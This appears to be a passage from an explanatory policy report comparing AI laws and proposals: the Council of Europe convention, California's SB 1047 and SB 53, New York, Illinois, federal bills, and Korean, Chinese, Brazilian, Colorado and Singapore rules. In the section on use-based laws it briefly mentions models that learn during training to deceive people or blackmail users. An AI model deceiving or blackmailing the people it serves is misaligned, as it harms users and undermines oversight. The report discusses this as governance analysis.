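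On agents, the panel concluded that institutions built to oversee static models do not fit systems that can do harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". It wants rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to take account of attribution and of who has operational control. It also found that nobody has yet made human oversight a measurable requirement that specifies when a person should step in or how to reverse an agent's actions. Without such a requirement, a court may be unsure whether a company did enough, even if the law places responsibility on the right company.

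UN Secretary-General António Guterres has recently spoken more about companies, but at the launch of the panel's report he told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

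The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes his comparison with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". In those industries, national authorities usually license or inspect the companies. A global framework could set out what national authorities should require of AI developers, but governments would probably still have to pass laws to make those requirements binding.

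### Why the Council of Europe regulates activities

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Unlike the OECD, G7 and UN texts above, the convention is a treaty, so once in force it binds the states that join it. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

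Article 2 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. The convention covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not define AI actors, providers or deployers.

The convention's focus on activities makes sense for a human rights treaty. Human rights law is about what states do and what they allow others to do, and every activity has a person or body carrying it out. A state can therefore regulate the activity without first deciding whether the software is defective. This focus also covers harm at stages that product law might miss, such as collecting people's personal data to train a system or continuing to use one that should have been retired. Research on systems not yet available is outside the convention, unless the testing itself could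 interfere with people's rights.

Another reason is that the drafters were not writing rules for a market. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes the aim as applying each state's existing human rights obligations to AI, and notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic side. The Council of Europe could therefore leave roles to each country's law, while the EU had to specify which company must affix a CE marking before a sale.

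Nearly every duty in the Council of Europe's AI convention begins "Each Party shall", and the parties are states or, if it joins, the EU. Some articles describe AI systems. Article 12, for example, concerns "the reliability of artificial intelligence systems", but it requires governments to promote that reliability. A company that sells an unreliable system does not breach the convention, though its government might if it has taken no appropriate measures.

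Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, how much a government must do depends on who is using the AI. If a public welfare agency uses AI to decide on benefits, or hires a contractor to do so, the state must apply the convention to the agency or contractor. For a private bank acting on its own account, the state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Each state declares its choice when it signs or ratifies and can change it later.

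In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova traces the treaty's coverage of public and private users of AI to negotiations within the Council of Europe. As a result of this coverage, two countries can both comply while treating the same bank quite differently. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence entirely.

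The EU is considering whether to join the convention. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* reproduces a proposed decision to approve the convention and its accompanying declarations on the EU's behalf. The AI Act is the obvious way to carry out much of the convention within the EU.

### What a rejected loan applicant could do

The applicant whom the bank's credit scorer wrongly rejected would get very different help from these texts.

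| Text | Whom it binds | What the applicant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Nobody | Cite it as a standard that the government has endorsed |
| OECD due diligence guidance | Nobody | Complain to a National Contact Point, if the bank is a multinational |
| G7 code | Nobody | Very little, unless the model's developer has made public commitments |
| UNESCO and General Assembly texts | Nobody | Press the government to legislate |
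| Council of Europe convention | States that have joined, once it is in force | Use whatever remedy national law provides |

The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that governments should do their best to keep, so a regulator cannot fine a bank for breaching principle 1.5. Governments set up offices called National Contact Points to promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and handle complaints about breaches. These offices can offer mediation and publish their conclusions, but they cannot order a bank to pay damages. The OECD also separates its guidance from legal liability, so a company that ignores it has not necessarily broken any law.

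The convention offers the applicant more, but only through their own government. Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, including enough information for people to contest a decision and a way to complain to the authorities. This duty applies only as far as the state's other international obligations require remedies and its legal system allows them. If the state has chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies, the applicant may have a weaker claim against the bank than against a public agency using the same software.

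A state that fails to provide a remedy faces little direct pressure under the convention, which creates no court and no fines. Each state must report on its measures within two years of joining and regularly after that, and must set up independent domestic oversight with adequate powers and resources. The parties also meet to discuss how the convention is working and to help settle disputes amicably. The European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints against governments, but it rules on a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

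Legislators can give voluntary texts legal force by copying them, as they did with the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD reports that legislation increasingly includes due diligence expectations based on its guidelines, but the OECD warns companies not to treat its new AI guidance as a blueprint for compliance. A bank that follows all six steps of the guidance could still break a national law that defines its role or duties differently.

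## Should a law cover powerful models or the companies that build them?

The United States has no federal statute on the most advanced AI, so state legislatures have done most of the drafting, and they began by defining which models a law would cover. California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its two main provisions would have required developers to submit a plan for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms" (mass casualties, or more than $500 million in damage) and to take reasonable care to avoid causing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the state laws that followed kept the 10^26 threshold.

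### How SB 1047 defined a powerful model

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares two versions of the California bill's definition of a covered model. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or enough that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version sent to the governor dropped the performance test and required that a newly trained model both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing.

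The May version would have extended to smaller models as developers learned to do more with less computation. The final version replaced "or" with "and", so its coverage would instead have narrowed as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halved, a developer could have used up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

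Drafters like computation for practical reasons. Bullock and colleagues point out that it is easy to measure and verify, and that developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether the law will apply. Its weakness is that it is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk.

No one derived the 10^26 threshold from evidence of danger. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had reached it when President Biden's executive order first used it in 2023. Grok 3 became the first to reach it, in February 2025. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most of SB 1047's supporters saw the threshold as a rough way to cover the models that came after GPT-4.

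### Small models that reason

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use rough proxies, but they object to this one because training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) to work through a problem before replying. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many of them at both, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

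Models of this kind also improve when they get more time to think about each question. A training threshold doesn't count that computation because it takes place after training. The threshold also doesn't cover cases where a developer runs dozens of small models in parallel and gives each a piece of a larger task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one big model just because each small model was cheap to train.

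Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, extends the worry to regulators' knowledge of the industry. Pretraining is the first and traditionally by far the largest stage of training. While it drove progress, a regulator could watch the few companies able to pay for it. If other methods take over, many more companies may reach the frontier, and a regulator that had relied on a general sense of which companies matter would then struggle to tell which ones to watch.

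The o1-mini example is a better argument against laws that examine each model separately than against computing thresholds in general. Under the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, the law covers a whole company once it builds one sufficiently large model, so it would cover o1-mini once OpenAI had built such a model.

### Counting the operations

A threshold also needs a rule for which computation counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to run an older model that writes synthetic training data. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together come to 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If generating the synthetic data also counts, the total is 1.15 × 10^26 and the law applies.

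Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions. When a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computation used to run it count as training? If a large model discovers a more efficient design, should a small model built to that design count as large? They accept that a legislature could answer all of these, but they fear that the answers would soon be outdated and differ between states, and that companies would arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Regulators would then end up spending their time auditing training runs.

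California's Senate Bill 53 has since settled how to treat the second figure in the example. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could still dispute whether to count that.

### Stolen algorithms and careless companies

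Some dangers do not come from any particular model, so better counting would not address them. For example, a foreign government could steal a powerful but poorly guarded training method and use it to build its own models, even though the developer's existing models may all be harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan also cite a company that fails to vet its staff and suffers sabotage, and one that quietly abolishes an internal safety body. A legislature could try to regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but it would have to describe them in advance, and the description might give away the secret.

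Some risks arise only when models are combined. In another of their examples, a developer has removed dangerous biological knowledge from its best model, a capable autonomous agent, but a weaker model in the same company still has that knowledge. Neither model is especially alarming alone. Whether they work together depends on the company's security and its rules for internal use, which tests of each model alone would not examine.

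Problems like these are the strongest argument for regulating companies, because they are too broad for any model-by-model rule. For example, no measure of models would detect a badly guarded trade secret. The argument from small reasoning models is weaker, because a legislature could respond to it just by finding a better measure of models.

### A trigger of $1 billion a year

The $1 billion trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers research spending planned for the current year as well as research spending in the previous year. Only research aimed at models with broad abilities comparable to, or beyond, those of a typical human counts. The trigger therefore still depends on a description of a technology, and a company near the $1 billion threshold could dispute which of its projects fit that description.

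Supporters of a trigger based on company spending expect it to need less revision than a computing threshold, because frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. Legislators without technical training should also find budgets easier to understand. A high spending threshold would spare startups and let the few qualified regulators concentrate on five to ten American firms.

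An entity-based law also avoids the need to define a new model. Many proposals require a developer to publish test results when it releases one, but developers constantly adjust, combine and repackage their existing models. Under an entity-based law, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in whatever it is training, storing or running. It would also report big decisions between these reports, whether or not it called the result a new model.

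A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before, and banking law, for instance, has tests for companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think there are so few firms at the frontier that any attempt would be easy to notice.

### Why they would not regulate uses instead

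A use-based law would avoid computing thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan first object that some of the most worrying risks arise during training, when no user is present. If a model has learned to deceive people, the business that buys it can seldom detect or fix this. A rule for users makes little sense when the danger is that the system will blackmail them.

They also doubt that legislators can list the important uses of a general-purpose technology in advance, and they expect a law based on such a list to burden far more people. Their main example is Texas House Bill 1709, which would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for the uses it covered. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, which affects who sees the advertisement.

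The employer in their example is a small business, although they describe the bill as exempting small businesses that use AI. Their objection still holds, because a medium-sized company would have had the same problem. But it is an objection to one very wide definition, and a narrower bill could have covered only the final decision to hire or reject. They accept that some use-based rules may be justified, and the objection about deception in training doesn't apply to a tool that ranks job applicants badly.

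### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, combines a computing test with a revenue test. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates keeps a company from avoiding the revenue test by developing its models in a small subsidiary.

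Every frontier developer has a few basic duties:

- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report giving the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company.
- It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
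- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

The heavier duties fall only on large frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

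Much of this content concerns the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. For example, the framework has to describe internal governance and how the company protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. But the security requirement covers only weights, so a developer could meet it and still leave a valuable training method on a badly protected server.

Maldonado reports that New York's RAISE Act originally used a computing threshold similar to California's, but also set a $100 million floor on computing costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and substituted California's language, so New York now also uses computation to decide who is a frontier developer and revenue to decide who is a large one. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Maldonado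 says matches the other two states' laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also counts California, New York and Illinois as the states with such laws.

The three statutes therefore combine a model-based test with an entity-based one. A company is covered only if it has a model above 10^26 operations, and its revenue then determines whether it falls into the upper tier. A company with large revenues but no such model has no duties under any of the three.

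### A rich firm and a poor one

Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, illustrate the consequences. Alder earns $40 billion a year and spends $3 billion of it on AI research. Its largest model took only 4 × 10^25 operations to train, but it reasons well and writes code as well as any model on the market. Birch has revenues of $20 million. Its investors paid $80 million for its only training run, which used 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

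| Rule | Alder (rich, small model) | Birch (poor, large model) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Probably covered, because of the model's performance | Covered |
| SB 1047, final version | Not covered | Not covered, because training cost under $100 million |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 and the laws modelled on it | Not covered | Basic duties only |

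Under California's law, Birch has to report safety incidents and Alder does not, although Alder's revenues are two thousand times Birch's. Both companies' models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training.

A defender of SB 53 could reply that Alder is unrealistic, since a company with that much money will eventually train a bigger model. That is probably true, and Alder would then become a large frontier developer. But its framework would only have to cover its frontier models, and SB 53 merely encourages developers to report incidents involving other models. If Alder's most dangerous product were an agent running on the small model, most of the law would still not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's design would cover the whole company, including the agent.

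A revenue test can miss a well-funded company that sells little. Suppose Birch had instead raised $5 billion from investors and spent $2 billion a year on research while selling almost nothing. California would still not treat it as large, because the state's test is based on revenue. A test based on spending would cover it. Revenue suits a legislature concerned about which companies can afford to comply, but investors' money can also pay the costs of compliance.

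### Capable agents from smaller firms

Birch trained its own model, but many firms that sell agents train nothing or only fine-tune somebody else's model. SB 53 covers a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A ten-person firm that connects a leading laboratory's model to customers' email and bank accounts is therefore outside the law, whatever the agent can do. The laboratory must assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe, but the firm that chose the agent's tools and permissions has no duties under the law. Sexton (2026) argues more generally, in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that products such as OpenAI's Codex are agentic systems and that rules for models will not cover them.

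The gap will matter more as strong models become cheaper. Maldonado lists several techniques, including distillation, that give a small model much of a large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's original text would have addressed distilled models, but its current text does not.

In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no "very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. They argue that strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They would rather invest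 heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

They reply that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies first. That is a sound reason to have an entity-based law, but not to rely on it alone.

### Defining the frontier by what a model can do

Several writers would replace the computation threshold with a capability test, which would cover both Alder's model and a well-made distilled one. Maldonado cites projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold that legislators set for a handful of models will soon cover many more. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Sexton also favours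 a capability-based definition that officials can adjust.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would first cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the computing figure on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a capability-based definition. Until then, the law would cover neither Alder, whose model is too small, nor the original Birch, which spent only $80 million.

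Ball and Ramakrishnan give two reasons for caution about using a model's capabilities to decide which companies a law covers. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, especially while a model is still in training. And if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one, which would be bad because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Even so, they would consider covering a developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators drafted the rule carefully.

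SB 53 makes a capability test hard to adopt in California. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Tests based on computation and revenue meet these criteria fairly well, but a capability test does badly on the first because a company can't measure a model's capabilities before training it.

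Companies have less incentive to avoid testing their models if someone else does the testing. A law could use a simple numerical threshold to decide which companies must open their models to outside testers, and then base the strictest duties on what the testers find. This would still miss a small firm below the threshold, unless the regulator could also designate particular models, as the European Commission can.

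### Three bills in Congress

The federal proposals were at first similar to California's design. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue, ArcaMax reported. Maldonado says its definition of a frontier model matched the states' definition. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

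On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the part on advanced AI into the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties, including independent audits and incident reports, that varied with the developer's size. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

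Senator Adam Schiff introduced a competing bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of another, the SAFE AI Act, in November and then a discussion draft. None of the three is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced AI, and a power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to comply with both California and federal law.

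| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
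| Use inside the company | Not the main focus of the July bill's summary | Approval concerns release | Evaluators test before internal deployment too |

All three bills target the most advanced AI, but they intervene at different points. MONITOR resembles medicines law in requiring approval for each product before its release. It therefore needs a workable answer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's question about when an altered model becomes a new one. If every small update needs approval, the regulator will receive more applications than it can handle, but if few do, a developer could make large changes through a series of small updates without approval.

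The SAFE AI draft is closer to banking supervision. ARI, which wants a similar system, models its proposed oversight team on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. The draft's testing before internal deployment would cover a developer that never releases its best model but uses it to trade on financial markets, an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep meaningful human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These limits apply to a company's whole research programme, so testing a finished model could not replace them.

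People disagree about whether private verifiers can do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the idea, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. ARI replies, in effect, that no healthy market of this kind exists yet, and would have the government conduct every examination at first. ARI's position is stronger for now, because verifiers have an obvious reason to be lenient when their clients choose them, and the government would need its own experts to notice that leniency.

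The SAFE AI draft would require more of the government and take longer to come into force. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. The sponsors intend the bill to set a minimum that states can build on and to impose civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer so far.

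## How do other national laws divide duties between those who build AI and those who use it?

The US laws on frontier developers bind the company that trained a model, but a person who is refused a loan or a job deals with a bank or an employer. Lawmakers who want to protect that person have to decide how to divide duties between the company that built the software and the business that used it. South Korea's government has put nearly all of the duties on the sellers. Colorado puts most of them on the business making the decision, and China concentrates on whoever offers a service to the public.

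### South Korea's two kinds of business operator

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first fully implemented law to apply one set of AI rules across many sectors. The Act places duties on two kinds of "AI business operator". A development operator develops AI and provides it to others, while a use operator uses AI supplied by a development operator to provide products or services.

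South Korea's AI Basic Act mostly doesn't specify which duties fall on those who build AI and which on those who use it. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds "scant detail" on this in the text and relies on a presidential decree and ministry guidelines for the rest.

The statute uses all three kinds of trigger. The main one is use-based and covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in a listed area. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list includes medical devices, hiring, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren. Operators must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, assign human oversight and keep records.

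A second set of safety duties applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, if they also use state-of-the-art technology and could have broad effects on safety or rights. Park doubts that any Korean model is that large. The third trigger depends on the organisation. A foreign operator must appoint a local representative if, for example, its annual turnover reaches 1 trillion won or it averages a million users in Korea.

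An ordinary reader would probably take a "use operator" to be a business such as an employer that screens applicants with AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT feared that this reading would burden every industry, so it adopted a different one in its guidelines. Park illustrates the ministry's reading with an example in which company A develops hiring software, B resells it, and C uses it to screen D, a job applicant.

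| | EU AI Act | Korean Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer | Provider | Development operator and use operator |
| B, the reseller | Distributor | Use operator |
| C, the employer | Deployer, with duties | User, whom the Act protects |
| D, the applicant | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Affected person, mostly unprotected |

Most of the operators' duties are to inform and protect users, so A and B end up protecting the employer. For D, operators need only "endeavor" to carry out an impact assessment, and they face no fine if they don't.

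Park objects that AI "does not read contracts to decide whom to affect". A job applicant, unlike an employer, cannot negotiate terms with the AI supplier. The guidelines also call for developers to monitor their systems and collect feedback after a sale, even though developers seldom have contact with the people affected by then. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may not know who its customers are. Park is not neutral, since he chaired the group whose draft became the prototype for the government's plan to amend the Act. But in places the ministry's own guidelines recommend considering affected people, which suggests that the ministry also saw the problem.

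A court could reject the ministry's reading, because the ministry's guidelines do not bind judges and, in Park's view, the statute's wording fits deployers better. So a Korean bank that buys a credit scorer seems to be a protected user today, but a court could decide it is an operator. The law firm Shin & Kim says a company that develops its own generative AI and provides loan screening services is both kinds of operator. If that includes a bank screening its own customers, a bank that built its scorer would have duties that a bank buying an identical one would not.

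Korea also has no counterpart to Article 25 of the EU AI Act. Neither the statute nor the guidelines specify whether a supplier's duties pass to a bank that turns a tool for summarising letters into a credit scorer.

Companies risk little under the Act for now. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), although the ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend what it is doing. During the Act's first year the ministry is imposing no fines and investigating only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Its guidelines also define high-impact AI narrowly. Hiring software, for example, counts only if it is fully automated.

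The Act is likely to change. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy committee decided to amend it and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Ten days later, 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported criticism that it remains unclear who owes which duties, and that procedures are lacking for assigning responsibility when an AI system itself acts and causes an accident.

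Legislators have proposed bills that would partly address both complaints. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes one that would make operators set the limits of an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another bill would divide the duty to label AI-generated content between developers, who would add a machine-readable mark, and companies offering services, which would add one that people can see.

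### China's service providers

China has no general AI statute, but its regulators have issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labelling. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, place most duties on the service provider, meaning any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface.

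The provider is responsible for the output as a producer of online content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report the matter. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model therefore can't blame the model's developer when the authorities object to an answer. The developer may also be a provider if it offers the model through an interface.

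These measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a bank that scores borrowers with an internal tool, although China's Personal Information Protection Law has its own rules on automated decisions about individuals.

Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. This duty began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, as 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide for companies. The 2023 rules on synthetic media extended filing to "technical supporters", which supply the technology behind another company's service. Both companies must then file, so the regulator knows about the supplier as well as the business that the public sees.

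In May 2026, three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes this as the first time China has treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right, not just as another application of language models. The University of Hong Kong's notice *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) mentions 19 priority scenarios in sectors such as energy, healthcare, banking and the courts.

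Guidelines of this kind can't create fines, because China's Administrative Penalty Law reserves that power for laws, regulations and formal ministry rules. A company that offers a generative AI agent to the public is presumably still a service provider under the 2023 measures. A draft guide to security when agents interact may set more detailed expectations. A national standards committee consulted on the draft until 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation* (2026).

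### Brazil's "AI agents" are people and companies

Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023 assigns duties to "AI agents" (*agentes de inteligência artificial*), which looks at first like a law that binds software. The bill uses "agent" in its older sense of someone who acts. The text that the Senate approved in December 2024 defines AI agents as three groups:

- developers, who create a system, or commission one, to market it or use it in a service under their own name
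- distributors, who make a system available for others to operate
- appliers (*aplicadores*), who use a system in their own name or for their own benefit

Under the bill, a program that books flights by itself is an AI system, and the travel company running it is an AI agent. "AI agent" here is closer in meaning to the OECD's "AI actors" than to the agents that technology companies advertise. Unlike the OECD, the Senate used a closed list of roles.

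The heavier duties apply when a system's purpose and context make it high-risk, as in recruitment or education. The data protection authority would coordinate enforcement with industry regulators. A company could face a fine of up to 50 million reais per violation or 2% of its revenue, and an order to stop supplying or operating the system.

The bill is not yet law. Park lists it as under review in the Chamber of Deputies, and the Chamber could change the roles as well as the duties.

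### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI statute before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The old law regulated "high-risk" AI systems. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

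The output counts only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. Advertising is excluded, so an employer that posts a vacancy on social media would avoid the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in the Texas bill, where the platform's algorithm might have needed an assessment.

The developer owes its duties mainly to the deployer. It must give the deployer instructions for monitoring and human review, notice of important updates, and documentation of intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the 2024 law would also have required developers to publish an inventory of uses and report known discrimination risks to the attorney general.

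The deployer deals with the person affected. It must give notice that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, look at the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". That last condition directly addresses the problem of employees who approve every recommendation, which the EU's oversight rules leave largely open. However, Colorado's review happens only if the person asks for it.

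Suppose the bank from the earlier example turns its letter-summarising assistant into a credit scorer in Colorado. The software company did not market the assistant for lending, so it owes the bank no documents under this law. The bank isn't a developer either, because the definition excludes businesses that build tools only for internal use. That leaves the bank as the deployer and the only company with duties. In the EU, the same bank would have to meet a provider's technical requirements, but Colorado imposes no equivalent requirements on anyone. A rejected applicant would know to complain to the bank, but no one has a duty under this law to make the scorer accurate.

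Only the attorney general can enforce the statute. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, but they keep their rights under existing anti-discrimination law. The new law requires a court hearing such a claim to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to.

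A developer with more bargaining power might try to make its customers cover its share of the liability by contract. Colorado voids such clauses where they would shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory acts. An exception protects developers whose customers used the product in unintended ways. The EU AI Act is more permissive on this point, at least for rebranded systems.

### Singapore's voluntary framework for agents

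Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and is based on the premise that people remain accountable for what an agent does. It mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. HKU contrasts the framework's bottom-up approach with the top-down approach of China's guidelines.

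Such an organisation should decide, before deployment, which tools and data the agent can use and which actions need a person's approval. It should then divide responsibility among its managers, product teams, security staff and the employees who work with the agent. It should use contracts to divide responsibility with outside companies, such as model developers and tool suppliers. It should also tell users what the agent can do and what remains their responsibility.

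This approach suits agents because the business that connects an agent to its payment system is usually best placed to disconnect it. The weakness is that the approach relies on contracts. A small retailer can't negotiate with a leading AI laboratory and will probably have to accept standard terms that leave it with most of the risk. No regulator can penalise either company for ignoring the framework, although Singapore's ordinary laws still apply to both.

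### When a car has no driver

Lawmakers had to assign responsibility earlier and more precisely in traffic law, because it punishes drivers and some cars no longer have one. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

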